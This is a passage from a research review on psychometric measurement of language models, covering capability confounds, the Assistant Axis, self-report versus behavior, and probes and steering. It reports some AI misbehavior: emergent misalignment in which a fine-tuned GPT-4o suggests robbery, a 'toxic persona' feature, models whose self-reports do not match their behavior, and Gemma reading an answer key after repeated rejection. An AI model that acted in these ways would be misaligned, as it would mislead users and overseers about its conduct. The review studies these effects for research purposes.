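The choice of tests probably explains part of the difference. One of the eight benchmarks rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful, and its scores correlated between −0.67 and −0.77 with two tests of refusing harmful ones. Petrova and Burden had no separate score for needless refusals, so a generally stricter model could score higher on many behaviors without scoring lower on any. The larger study also used several scoring methods rather than one judge. Its three-factor result is uncertain because one version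 of the analysis supported two factors.

### Capability in safety scores

Petrova and Burden's general factor correlated 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, across the 19 models with both scores. They conclude that capability explains about 52% of the variance in alignment. With so few models, the 95% interval for that share runs from about 16% to 78%.

*Safetywashing* (2024) warned that developers could present general improvements in capability as progress in safety. It extracted a capabilities component that explained around 70% of models' performance across benchmarks, then correlated this component with scores on each safety benchmark. A high correlation suggests that the safety benchmark largely measures capability, though a benchmark with a low correlation may still be a poor one.

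Capability correlates differently with different safety measures. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a combined score on two knowledge tests correlated 0.60 with success at customer-service tasks, 0.08 with resistance to jailbreaks, and −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. These figures come from 20 or 21 models, and the negative correlation weakened to −0.16 when the study expanded to 40 models.

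Whether a benchmark looks heavily or barely confounded with capability can also depend on how it is scored. One of their benchmarks asks models to label records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe. Scores on one of the knowledge tests correlated 0.71 with accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe records, but only 0.16 with accuracy on the safe records alone.

### The Assistant Axis

The assistant character has a measurable counterpart in models' activations. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. The models answered the same 240 questions in each role under five system prompts, which gave 1,200 replies per role. The researchers used a judge model to remove replies that did not fit the role, then averaged the activations over the rest to get a vector for each role.

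Principal component analysis of these vectors gave a similar first component in all three models, with bards and ghosts at one end and reviewers and consultants at the other. The roles' positions on this component correlated above 0.92 between every pair of models. Activations from the models' ordinary replies lay almost at the consultant end, but near the middle of the other components.

To measure this more directly, Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis:

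axis = (mean activations in ordinary replies) − (mean of the vectors for fully played roles)

Its cosine with the first component was above 0.71 in each model's middle layer, so the two directions are similar but not identical.

Many traits lie partly along this axis. In Qwen 3 32B, the directions for "transparent", "grounded" and "flexible" pointed toward the assistant end, and those for "enigmatic", "subversive" and "dramatic" pointed away. When Lu and colleagues repeated the procedure with 240 traits instead of roles, the first component ran from conscientious, methodical and calm to flippant, mercurial and bitter. A calmness probe and a conscientiousness probe could therefore agree because both partly detect whether the model is behaving as it usually does. For example, if two probe directions each have a cosine of 0.7 with the axis and their remaining components are perpendicular, the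 cosine between them is 0.49.

Evaluation (how good or bad a role is) and assistant character (how close it is to the assistant) are at least partly separate factors. Lu and colleagues gave Qwen 3 32B a role and an unrelated question, then asked it something harmful. The farther its first reply was from the assistant end, the more often it gave a harmful answer to the second question, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. But the model gave more harmful answers as a demon than as an angel, even though the two roles were about equally far from the assistant.

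The axis also describes differences between roles within one model, whereas Petrova and Burden compared different models. Both results could be right even if they involve different factors.

Studies of the Big Five disagree about how much trait directions overlap. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (Bhandari, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports that the five directions share a low-dimensional subspace. This is weak evidence for a general factor, because five directions cannot span more than five dimensions. *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that directions for different traits were roughly perpendicular, with exceptions such as "nervous" and "careless", which pointed partly the same way. However, even perpendicular directions can give correlated scores.

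### One direction that moves many behaviors

Correlations cannot show whether a shared dimension causes the behaviors that correlate with it. Steering can test this. The best example comes from emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad output makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. In Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a version of GPT-4o trained on incorrect car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly.

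The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many features, each with its own direction. They looked for features that became more active after the bad training. One was active mainly on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers to a varied set of questions, and subtracting it from the badly trained models reduced such answers. They limited the steering so that no more than 10% of replies became incoherent, so general damage to the model is an unlikely explanation.

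So one direction can change many behaviors at once, but this one did not change all of them. The toxic persona feature made the model recommend illegal acts more often without making its factual claims less accurate, while a feature for sarcasm and satire did produce factual errors. Ten features strongly affected misalignment, and different kinds of bad training activated different combinations of them. Even in this case, a single misalignment score would hide real differences. The experiment doesn't show that the toxic persona feature explains why ordinary released models differ from one another.

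### Removing a general factor

The simplest remedy is residualizing, which means predicting each score from the general factor and analyzing only what is left over. For two measures x and y and a factor g, the correlation between the leftovers is

r(xy without g) = [r(xy) − r(xg) · r(yg)] / √{[1 − r(xg)²] · [1 − r(yg)²]}

With the earlier correlation of 0.49 and the two loadings of 0.7, this gives exactly 0. Petrova and Burden's results allow a rougher calculation. Their 37 behaviors had an average loading of 0.74, so two typical behaviors correlate about 0.55. If capability affects them only through the general factor, each correlates about 0.53 with capability. Removing capability then lowers the 0.55 to about 0.37, so much of the overlap would remain.

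Residualizing removes a general factor only as well as the factor is measured. If a capability index has a reliability of 0.70, the correlation of 0.49 drops to 0.22 instead of 0, and a researcher could mistake the remainder for a link between the traits. Residualizing also makes scores less reliable. If a score has a reliability of 0.80 and the factor accounts for 49% of its variance, removing the factor leaves 31% for the trait and 20% for error, so the reliability of what remains is 0.61.

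Wang, Han and colleagues were limited by small samples. After adjusting for the knowledge tests, they found no significant relation between any of three agent-safety scores and success at customer-service tasks. They did not treat this as evidence of discriminant validity, because the interval for one of the scores ran from −0.79 to 0.23. The adjusted correlation between refusing or failing at harmful agent tasks and resisting jailbreaks stood out at 0.72. This is convergent evidence, because both tests measure compliance with harmful requests.

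Researchers should measure the general factor separately from the traits, for example with capability tests that don't contribute to the trait scores. If they instead estimate the factor as each model's average over the traits in the study and subtract it, the subtraction automatically creates negative correlations between the traits, as naive scoring of forced-choice questionnaires does.

With probes, the researcher can remove the Assistant Axis from the activations before taking a reading. If v is the axis scaled to length 1, each activation vector h becomes h − (h · v)v. However, one axis may not suit every language. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026), assistant directions had an average cosine with the English axis of 0.725 for languages with plentiful training data and 0.604 for languages with little. Removing the English axis would therefore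 leave more of the assistant direction in the languages with little data.

Steering needs a different correction, because adding any direction that overlaps with the axis moves the activations along it. *Many Are My Names* (2026) estimates this movement from random features with the same overlap, and counts only movement beyond that as an effect of the steered feature.

A bifactor model estimates the general factor and the traits together:

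score = c · general factor + a · trait + error

In a bifactor model, the general factor affects every measure, each trait affects only its own measures, and the factors do not correlate. This avoids choosing an outside measure of the general factor, but it requires many cases. Nine measures require 27 parameters, or 36 with method factors, so five cases per parameter would require 135 or 180 language models. Bifactor models also tend to fit well even when a different structure produced the data.

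A general factor is hard to test with only three traits. If the traits correlate 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, loadings of 0.87, 0.69 and 0.58 on a single factor reproduce all three correlations exactly. Most other sets of three positive correlations also have an exact solution, so a good fit is not evidence for a general factor. Testing whether one factor is enough requires at least four traits.

The other remedies change the study's design. Matching traits for desirability reduces the influence of evaluation, and Okada and colleagues showed that this can work in questionnaires, with some loss of accuracy. They used desirability ratings from two language models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the match depends on what those models rate as desirable. Researchers could similarly match the example texts for two probes on overall quality. Neither kind of matching removes differences in capability.

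A researcher can also include traits on which a generally "good" model should not score well across the board, such as refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. If scores on both rise together, strictness cannot explain it. If they move in opposite directions, as they did for Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, a single good-to-bad factor cannot explain the results. However, the two traits may be opposite ends of one dimension, so a correlation of −0.77 rules out a simple halo but is poor evidence that the tests measure two separate things.

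### When the factor is the construct

Removing a general factor is a mistake if the factor is part of what the researcher wants to measure. Suppose three tests measure how often a model adds warnings, asks for confirmation and declines risky tasks. A general factor across them may be caution, and removing it would leave only what is specific to each test.

Whether to adjust a measure for a general factor depends on how the construct is defined. Factual accuracy includes knowing the answer, so adjusting for capability removes part of the construct. Honesty, in the sense of saying what one believes, does not require knowing much, so the same adjustment makes more sense. Sycophancy is harder to classify. If training made flattery part of the assistant character, removing the Assistant Axis from a sycophancy probe could also remove the flattery.

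Whether to adjust scores for a general factor also depends on the study's purpose. Someone choosing a model to handle private data needs the raw score, which shows how often the model leaks. A model that leaks less because it understands instructions better is still the safer choice. The adjusted score is needed to test whether a new kind of privacy training works, because otherwise a more capable model could look better trained. Researchers should decide which factors to remove before seeing the results, and report the matrix with and without the adjustment.

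The adjusted matrix also has to pass the convergent validity test again. In the example at the start, removing the general factor lowers the different-trait correlations from 0.49 to 0 and the same-trait correlations from 0.58 to 0.18. Distinguishing 0.18 from zero would take about 125 models. If the same-trait correlations vanish even in a large sample, either the factor was the construct or the measures never captured anything more specific, and the matrix alone cannot show which.

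## Whether self-reports agree with behavior

Comparing self-report with behavior requires only text, so researchers can do it with closed models as well as open ones. Five studies from 2025 and 2026 each made this comparison in 11 to 25 models. In most of them, questionnaires predicted behavior poorly, but how poorly depends on how much agreement one should expect.

Self-reports predict behavior only modestly in people too. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* cites research finding that broad personality traits rarely correlate above about 0.20 with a specific behavior, while intentions to perform a specific act correlate about 0.47 with performing it. A study needs about 190 independent cases for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.20, and about 33 for one of 0.47. The studies below that compare models with one another have 16 to 25 models, which is too few to distinguish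 a correlation of 0.20 from zero, but they can show whether a questionnaire predicts behavior well enough to replace a behavioral test.

### Human questionnaires

Han and colleagues gave 12 instruct models questionnaires on the Big Five and self-regulation, then, in separate conversations, tasks on risk-taking, bias, honesty and sycophancy. In the risk task, the model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, winning points for good cards and losing them for bad ones. In the bias task, it matches words such as "good" and "bad" with names typical of different social groups. In the honesty task, it answers factual questions and states its confidence twice, which shows whether its confidence matches its accuracy and stays the same on review. In the sycophancy task, it answers a moral dilemma, then answers again after a user gives the opposite opinion.

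Each model completed every measure 27 times, under different system prompts, temperatures and random seeds. Han and colleagues checked whether each trait was related to each task in the direction expected from studies of people. About 24% of the relations were statistically significant, and 52% of those had the expected direction, compared with 50% expected by chance. Among all relations, significant or not, the share with the expected direction ranged from 45% for neuroticism to 62% for agreeableness. Qwen3 235B was the only model clearly above chance, at 82%.

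The weak link between self-reports and behavior in people does not fully explain this result. With 27 independent observations, the observed correlation would have the right sign about 84% of the time if the true correlation were 0.20, and about 69% of the time if it were 0.10. A better defense of the questionnaires is that 27 runs of one model may differ very little in the trait.

Persona prompts avoid this problem because they deliberately create large differences. Han and colleagues told models to be agreeable, then tested whether they could tell from the scores which runs had used the prompt. An increase of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that a run had used the prompt by at least 36, while the same increase in sycophancy multiplied them by at most 1.4. A self-regulation prompt likewise changed self-reports but had no significant effect on risk-taking.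 Han and colleagues call this gap between self-reports and behavior the "personality illusion" in a summary for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML.

These comparisons are indirect because no trait in the study was measured with both a questionnaire and a task. For example, agreeable people tend to conform more, but an agreeable character could reasonably stick to its answer on a moral dilemma.

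*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, by Jung and colleagues, matches questionnaires and tasks more closely. The researchers gave 17 models established tests of sexism, racism and morality, then compared the scores with behavior in the 16 that followed the task instructions well enough. For sexism, each model wrote reference letters for 24 women and 24 men, and the researchers counted gender-stereotyped words. For racism, each model recommended neighborhoods to users who differed only in race, and the researchers measured how much better off the neighborhoods were when the user was white. For morality, each model gave advice on everyday dilemmas.

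The correlations between test scores and behavior on tasks were all weakly positive or negative. For sexism and racism they were negative, so models that scored lower on these tests tended to behave in more sexist or racist ways. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a low sexism score but described female candidates in reference letters with phrases such as "warm and generous spirit". Jung and colleagues suggest that a blunt test item such as "Women are too easily offended" triggers safety training, while a request for a reference letter does not.

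Model size may also contribute to the negative correlation for racism. Larger models within a family tended to score lower on the racism test but give more unequal housing advice. They might know more about which neighborhoods are wealthy and who lives there, in which case the unequal advice would partly be an effect of capability. The sample is also small, and with 16 models a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.50 in either direction to differ significantly from zero.

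The tests correlated with one another as they do in people. For example, sexism and racism scores correlated 0.47, which Jung and colleagues count as convergent validity. But in a multitrait-multimethod matrix, this is a correlation between different traits measured by the same method. Training a model to reject offensive statements would lower both scores, regardless of how the model behaved in other situations. With 17 models, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.01 to 0.78.

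### Questionnaires closer to what models do

Questionnaires written for humans often ask about things a chatbot never does, so a poor match between its answers and its behavior could be due to the items. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Google, rewrote 155 items on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness as statements about giving advice. For example, an item about putting oneself in another person's shoes when upset became a recommendation to do so.

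For each statement, the researchers then generated scenarios in which a user has to choose between an action that fits the statement and one that goes against it. In one scenario on impulsiveness, a flash sale for a trip to Iceland ends in five minutes and the user hasn't checked their savings. The researchers kept 2,262 scenarios after three people confirmed that each one tested its statement. To check these reviewers, the researchers paired 100 scenarios with the wrong statements, and the rejection rate rose from 8% to 87%.

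Taubenfeld and colleagues had 25 models answer every scenario 20 times in their own words, telling them to recommend one of the two actions. They compared the answers with self-reports only on scenarios where fewer than 70% of people agreed on an action. If nearly everyone prefers one action, a model may recommend it because it is obviously right, regardless of the model's general tendency.

All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. This contrast is limited evidence against the self-reports, because average levels don't affect correlations and the share of impulsive recommendations depends on which scenarios the researchers wrote, so 50% isn't a natural midpoint. How the models rank is better evidence, and self-reports often failed to predict their ranking on behavior. Individual models also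 did not reliably follow a statement more often when they agreed with it more strongly, and for several traits the relation was negative. The paper's text gives no correlation coefficients, so the results are hard to compare with the figures for people.

The models may also have differed too little for any questionnaire to rank them. In a sample of ten models from different families, an average of at least 83% gave the same recommendation, even on scenarios that divided people evenly.

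In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras wrote 300 new items about things language models do, such as adding disclaimers or refusing harmless requests. Each model answered every item 30 times. Factor analysis of the 240 rating items gave five traits: responsiveness (adapting to the user), deference (withholding its own judgment), guardedness (caution and refusal), boldness (originality and confidence) and verbosity (unrequested additions such as caveats and offers of help).

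To measure behavior, Contreras collected 100 replies from each model to 20 everyday prompts. Three LLM judges rated the replies on the five traits, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. The correlations across models were:

| Trait | Self-report with people's ratings | Self-report with LLM judges | People's ratings with LLM judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
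| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Mean | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

People and LLM judges agreed fairly well about how the models behaved, so the models differed in ways that self-reports could have predicted. The mismatch was clearest for guardedness. Its human ratings were the most reliable of the five traits, but self-reports were unrelated to them. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, rated itself slightly less guarded than average, while people rated it almost two standard deviations more guarded than average. After correcting for attenuation, the correlations between self-reports and rated behavior were between −0.18 and 0.26 for every trait except verbosity.

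The average of 0.09 has a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18. The upper end is close to the 0.20 for broad traits in people, so the models are not dramatically worse by that standard. But these items describe particular habits, and one would expect self-reports of habits to match behavior more closely than self-reports of broad traits do.

Even the result for verbosity is fragile. Self-reported verbosity correlated only 0.12 with the number of words in the replies. Its reported correlation of 0.40 with people's ratings depends largely on one model, GPT-5.4 Nano, which described itself as 3.7 standard deviations less verbose than average and which people also rated the least verbose. The standardized scores in the paper's appendix give a correlation of 0.35 instead of 0.40, and removing GPT-5.4 Nano lowers it to 0.11.

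For responsiveness, self-reports agreed much better with LLM judges than with people. The difference was significant (p = 0.04), but only in a single test that was not corrected for the other traits. Controlling for length, formatting and exclamation marks did not weaken the agreement with the judges. Contreras suggests that judges and tested models may have learned the same idea of what a helpful assistant sounds like, in which case their agreement would overstate validity.

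Another result suggests that self-reports disagree with behavior because they are inconsistent with each other. The other 60 items described a situation and asked which of four replies the model would give. Scores on these items correlated −0.07 on average with scores on rating items about the same tendencies. If two kinds of self-report don't agree, at least one of them can't agree well with behavior.

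### Intentions about one specific act

In June 2026, largely the same researchers who had described the personality illusion published *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, a partial defense of self-report. They pointed out that the earlier study had used broad traits, which predict specific acts weakly in people, and had put questionnaires and tasks in separate conversations. Self-reports might match behavior better if they were about the task itself and the model could still see its questionnaire answers while doing it.

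The new items came from the theory of planned behavior, which holds that attitudes, social pressure and a sense of control shape people's intentions, which in turn shape their behavior. Before the card game, a model rated statements such as "I intend to flip cards carefully", whereas a Big Five item would cover only whether it is cautious in general. Eleven models answered both kinds of item and did the same four kinds of task as before, either in one conversation or in separate ones. No prompt told them to act consistently with their answers.

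The first two columns of numbers below show how strongly the specific items correlated with behavior, averaged over the models. The last two show how similar the self-reports and the behavior were across the two conditions.

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Stability of self-reports | Stability of behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.59 | −0.02 |
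| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

When models stated their intentions and did the tasks in the same conversation, the correlation between intentions and behavior averaged 0.40 for the first three tasks, which is within the usual range for people. The Big Five did no better than 0.07 on these tasks under the same conditions. Of 88 correlations between Big Five traits and behavior, only three were significant, and two of those had the wrong sign. Because stated intentions did better, the poor results with broad traits do not show that all self-reports are useless.

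In separate conversations, models' self-reports of sycophancy no longer agreed with their behavior. The stability columns suggest that this happened because taking the questionnaire out of the conversation changed how the models behaved. Their self-reports were fairly similar in both conditions (0.59), but their sycophantic behavior in one condition was unrelated to their behavior in the other (−0.02). For Qwen3 235B, behavior in the two conditions was almost exactly opposite (−0.96).

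Priming would produce this pattern. The items describe a particular policy, such as going along with other people's opinions, and the model then tends to follow it as if it were a mild instruction. Its answers match its behavior because the same text influences both. Priming would also explain why Big Five answers matched behavior poorly in a shared conversation, since a question about being cautious in general gives little guidance on how to play a card game.

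Agreement on honesty mostly persisted when self-reports and behavior were measured in separate conversations, so priming can't fully explain it. The researchers call this result provisional because they could not cleanly apply a check that removes a model's general tendency to give high or low ratings. Averaged over all the tasks, only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku (0.65) and Llama 3.3 70B (0.66), kept a clearly positive correlation in separate conversations. The correlation for Qwen3 235B, the one success in the earlier study, fell from 0.72 to −0.14.

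The negative correlations for implicit bias were expected, and the study presents them as consistent with its theory. Models gave more stereotyped answers in the settings where they reported a stronger intention to avoid bias. The study's explanation is that people who try hard to suppress a bias can show the same reversal. A correlation of −0.66 means the self-report contains information about behavior. But two measures of one trait should correlate positively, so in a multitrait-multimethod matrix this result counts against convergent validity.

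Using thirty personas did not restore the lost agreement between self-reports and behavior. In separate conversations, the personas raised the correlation for sycophancy only from −0.07 to 0.09 and lowered the correlation for honesty from 0.53 to 0.38.

The comparison with people is also loose, because the figure of 0.47 describes differences between people, whereas these correlations describe differences between settings of the same model. Studies of people usually record behavior some time after asking about intentions. This resembles the separate conversations, except that people can remember their earlier answers and a model in a new conversation cannot.

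Separate conversations are the relevant test for predicting what a deployed model will do, because users don't normally give a model a questionnaire first. In separate conversations, specific items were informative about honesty, weakly informative about risk-taking and uninformative about sycophancy.

### Which cells of the matrix these studies fill

| Study | Cases | Same trait, self-report with behavior | Different traits |
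|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | 27 runs of each of 12 models | None | Questionnaire traits with each other and with tasks |
| Jung and colleagues | 16 or 17 models | Sexism, racism, five moral values | Some pairs within self-report |
| Taubenfeld and colleagues | 25 models; statements within each model | Four traits, shown as plots | None |
| Contreras | 25 models | Five traits | Pairs within self-report; self-report with text measures such as word count |
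| *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* | About 54 settings of each of 11 models | Four traits | Big Five traits with tasks |

None of the five papers fills the cells for probes and steering or assembles a full matrix of self-report and behavior, so most of the evidence is about convergent validity. The lack of evidence on discriminant validity matters little where same-trait correlations are near zero, because those measures have already failed the first of Campbell and Fiske's criteria. It matters more for honesty, where the correlation is 0.53. Without knowing how well the honesty items predict sycophancy or risk-taking, we can't tell whether they measure honesty in particular.

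The matrix in Contreras's study correlates the five new traits with the Big Five. The strongest of its 25 correlations is 0.53, between boldness and extraversion, and none is significant after correction for multiple tests. This suggests that the new questionnaire measures something other than the Big Five. But no trait appears in both questionnaires, so the matrix has no validity diagonal.

The same paper comes closest to testing discriminant validity against behavior when it correlates self-reports with features of the replies. The number of words correlated 0.46 with self-reported guardedness but 0.12 with self-reported verbosity, so the wrong trait predicted length better. With 30 such correlations, one or two would be this strong by chance. The paper also lists almost every model's score on all five traits from self-report, people and LLM judges, which is nearly everything needed to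 calculate the missing correlations.

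## Whether probes and steering agree with self-reports and behavior

Comparing self-reports with behavior can't show whether either one matches anything inside the model, but a probe can help. If a model's happiness ratings rise and fall with the readings of a happiness probe, the two measures support each other. Steering can test whether changing the model's activations along the probe's direction changes the ratings.

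### Ratings and probes in the same conversation

Martorell and Bianchi made the fullest comparison of this kind. They studied wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight instruct models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model held 100 ten-turn conversations on the same 100 topics, with Gemini 2.5 Flash playing the user. After every reply, the researchers asked how happy the model was "right now, from 0 to 9", or the equivalent for another state. They kept each question and answer out of the conversation history so that one rating could not influence the next.

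Each probe is read twice, first as an average over the reply before the question and then at the start of the model's answer to it. A rating is supposed to match the first reading.

Probe readings taken before the question were only weakly related to the ratings. Wellbeing was the only state for which the two were consistently linked. When its probe reading was one standard deviation higher, the rating was 0.05 to 0.18 standard deviations higher, and this was significant in six of the eight models. For the other three states, only 9 of 24 associations were significant, and two of those were negative. Where the link was positive and significant, the probe explained an average of 2.0% of the variance in ratings, or a correlation of about 0.14. Ratings of wellbeing, interest and focus tended to rise during a conversation while the probe readings fell.

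Bad probes are unlikely to explain why ratings and probe readings differ. When the researchers steered replies along each probe's direction, a judge model could usually tell which reply showed more of the state (median accuracy 82%). Telling a model to reply as happily as possible also raised its happiness reading on the probe. However, the probes may measure the mood a reply expresses rather than a state of the model. In that case, a rating could differ from the probe reading because the rating measures something else, though it would still be a poor guide to the reply's mood.

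The link was much stronger after the question. It was positive and significant in 19 of the 32 combinations of model and state, up from 13, and in those 19 the probe explained 13.6% of the variance (a correlation of about 0.37). Reading a single token instead of a whole reply doesn't explain the improvement, because the average link was close to zero for every state at the start of the model's next ordinary reply, with no rating question before it.

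### Measurement that changes the state

Asking the question about feelings moved the probe readings by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, compared with readings at the start of the next ordinary reply. A question about the length of the previous reply moved them just as far, so mentioning feelings did not cause the shift.

Asking a rating question also changed how the conversations ranked on these readings. Readings at the start of consecutive ordinary replies had a median correlation of 0.50, but readings taken just after a rating question correlated only 0.12 with those at the start of the next ordinary reply. An equal shift in every reading would have left the correlations unchanged.

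Martorell and Bianchi point out that reporting an emotion can change it in people too. A researcher should therefore read the probe before asking for a self-report, and compare the reading with one from a conversation that continues without the question. Earlier studies that compared self-reports with probes read the probe only after the question, which probably made the self-reports look more accurate.

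The stronger link after the question could also be partly circular. The model produces its rating from the same activations that the probe reads at that point, so a model about to answer 8 may already represent a high rating there. When the researchers instead read the probe after the question about length, it was almost unrelated to the happiness rating, as this explanation predicts.

Steering gives better evidence that the probed directions affect the ratings. Steering along a state's own direction changed its rating as expected in 25 of 32 combinations, by an average of 0.9 to 2.1 points between the negative and positive doses. The comparison with random directions covered only the two smallest Llama models, where four of the eight effects exceeded those of all 20 random directions. Martorell and Bianchi steered along each direction only while asking about its own state, so the results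 fill only the diagonal of a steering-response matrix. The happiness direction might raise focus ratings as much as happiness ratings.

### How the ratings do on the Campbell–Fiske criteria

The study measures four traits with two methods each, which allows a fairly direct check of whether the methods agree. It compares conversations within each model and adjusts the correlations for drift over the ten turns.

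| Criterion | Before the question | After the question |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The rating is related to its own probe | Weakly, and consistently only for wellbeing | On average for all four states (0.09 to 0.33) |
| 2. It is more closely related to its own probe than to other probes | Not the main comparison | In 9 of 32 combinations |
| 3. It is more closely related to its own probe than to other ratings (average correlation 0.23) | No (0.02 to 0.11) | On average for wellbeing (0.33) and interest (0.27), but not for every state |
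| 4. The states are related to each other in the same way in both methods | Doubtful: ratings correlate 0.23 on average, probes −0.10 | Doubtful: ratings correlate 0.23 on average, probes 0.02 |

The ratings fail the second criterion most clearly. With four probes, a rating would match its own probe best in 8 of 32 combinations by chance, and the ratings did so in 9. Five of those were for wellbeing, which leaves 4 of 24 for the other states. In Llama 3.1 8B, the wellbeing rating had a link of 0.77 with the interest probe but only 0.10 with the wellbeing probe. Overall, the ratings were still slightly more specific to their own probes than they were when the probes' labels were shuffled.

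The probes do not all measure the same thing. Correlations between their readings explained only about 11% of the variation in how closely ratings followed the wrong probes, so overlap between the probes accounts for little of this mismatch.

The ratings did not become more valid with model size, at least up to 27 billion parameters. Larger models' ratings of different states were less correlated with each other, but the ratings did not follow their own probes any more specifically, and the link before the question did not improve either. The lower correlations are therefore not good evidence of better discriminant validity.

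The ratings also depended little on whose state the question was about. A model's rating of its own state was linked to its ratings of "the assistant" (0.31 to 0.44) and of the user (0.27 to 0.38). Much of the self-report may therefore be a judgment about the mood of the conversation.

A model's self-reports can also be too high or too low overall. *A J space based metric for model valence* compares self-reports with an internal score for how positive or negative a model's state is. The self-reports were more positive than the score in Gemma 3 4B and more negative in Mistral Small 24B. Such differences would distort a comparison of models based on their self-reports.

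### Wellbeing measures that agree with each other

*AI Wellbeing*, a 2026 study from the Center for AI Safety, reports much better agreement between two measures of "functional wellbeing". The term means behavior that would indicate good or bad welfare in a sentient being, whether or not the model is conscious. The researchers inserted conversation transcripts into a model's context as if it had taken part in them. For one measure, the model compared two conversations and chose which had made it "more happy / less sad". For the other, it rated how happy a single conversation had made it, from 1 to 7.

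The researchers converted the choices into a score for each conversation. Williams (2026) reports in *Do bots feel bad?* that these scores correlated with the ratings at 0.47 on average across 42 models, and more strongly in more capable models. The Center for AI Safety sees growing agreement between its measures as evidence that functional wellbeing can be measured.

A correlation of 0.47 is respectable, but the two methods are very similar. Both use verbal questions about how happy a transcript made the model, so by Campbell and Fiske's standard their agreement is closer to reliability than to validity. The correlation is also across conversations, so it doesn't show that the measures agree about which models are happier. Hung compared models and found that most differences between them depended on the instrument.

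Two of the study's measures are less similar to these. One is a linear probe, which predicted the choices of 12 open models with 82.9% accuracy, compared with 84.6% for scores fitted directly to the choices, so the activations contain the relevant information. But the researchers trained the probe on the choice scores, so it would have learned whatever drove the choices, including any bias.

The other is a "stop button", a command that lets the model end a conversation. Models tended to use it more in conversations with low wellbeing scores. This is the study's strongest convergent evidence, because ending a conversation is very different from answering a question about happiness. However, the relation was much weaker in some models than in others, and Williams suggests that it might not involve wellbeing. Developers train models to recognize inappropriate requests, and this training might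 lead a model both to end such conversations and to describe them as sad.

Jailbreak attempts (−1.63) and violent threats (−1.33) had very low average scores, as Williams's explanation predicts. But so did conversations with a user in crisis (−1.34) and requests for low-quality search-engine content (−1.17), which are not obviously forbidden, so inappropriateness is probably not the whole explanation. A better test would have models rate how appropriate each conversation is, then check whether the wellbeing measures agree more with each other than with those ratings. Without a second trait such as appropriateness for comparison, the 0.47 is evidence of convergent validity only.

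Researchers at the Center for AI Safety also optimized inputs to win the pairwise comparisons. These inputs raised self-ratings and made replies more positive, and the researchers take this as evidence of a shared construct. One of the texts describes warm sunlight, children's laughter and feeling safe and loved. A model that merely recognized this description as pleasant would also choose it, rate it highly and reply cheerfully. The same explanation could apply to the optimized images, which look like noise to people but which models describe as kittens and smiley faces.

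Williams's broader criticism is that the evidence does not distinguish feeling good or bad from preferring something, judging it valuable, attributing a feeling to a character or playing a role. Pleasure and pain are an agent's own feelings, and they normally motivate it to seek more or less of whatever causes them, and sometimes to change the feeling itself, as when a person takes a painkiller. The stop button tests only some of these features. Williams proposes keeping the conversation fixed and steering the model along the Center's probe direction to see whether it presses the button more often.

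Some researchers nevertheless treat convergence as a requirement. *Desiderata for functional welfare experiments on LLMs* argues that a successful intervention on welfare should move several measures coherently, since a change in one may only mean that the model has stopped expressing the state. Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, make convergence one of three tests. When they repeatedly rejected Gemma 3 27B's answers, several indicators of frustration rose, and the model read an answer key 38 percentage points more often. This shows that rejection affects several measures at once, but to show that they all measure frustration, the researchers would also need a measure of something else that rejection could change, such as confidence.

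### Steering choices without changing the text

Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, ran an experiment close to the one Williams proposes. A model wrote short passages about visits to two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7". They then had it process the same text again, steering it toward a positive or negative state only during the passages about one zone. Finally, they switched the steering off and asked the model which zone to continue in.

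The text was identical in every condition, so the model could not have been reacting to more cheerful passages, a common problem when steering changes both the text and the choice. Steering could still affect the choice because a language model stores intermediate results for text it has already processed and reuses them later. In five of seven models, these stored results shifted the choice toward positively steered zones and away from negatively steered ones, and stronger steering had a larger effect.

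The effect was about as large when the passages described another person's visit, and it carried over to predictions about what someone who had never visited either zone would choose. Berg and Kaiser conclude that the models represented the steered state as a property of the zone rather than a record of their own feelings. Steering and choice therefore agree, but both may reflect whether a place is good rather than how the model feels.

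### Altruism and forgiveness in economic games

*Persona Vectors in Games* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) compared three measures of altruism in Qwen 2.5-7B. The researchers derived an altruism direction from contrasting replies to moral dilemmas, then had the model play games about sharing money or cooperating. For each reply, they had GPT-4.1-mini rate how altruistic it sounded, used a probe to measure the model's activations along the altruism direction, and recorded what the model chose.

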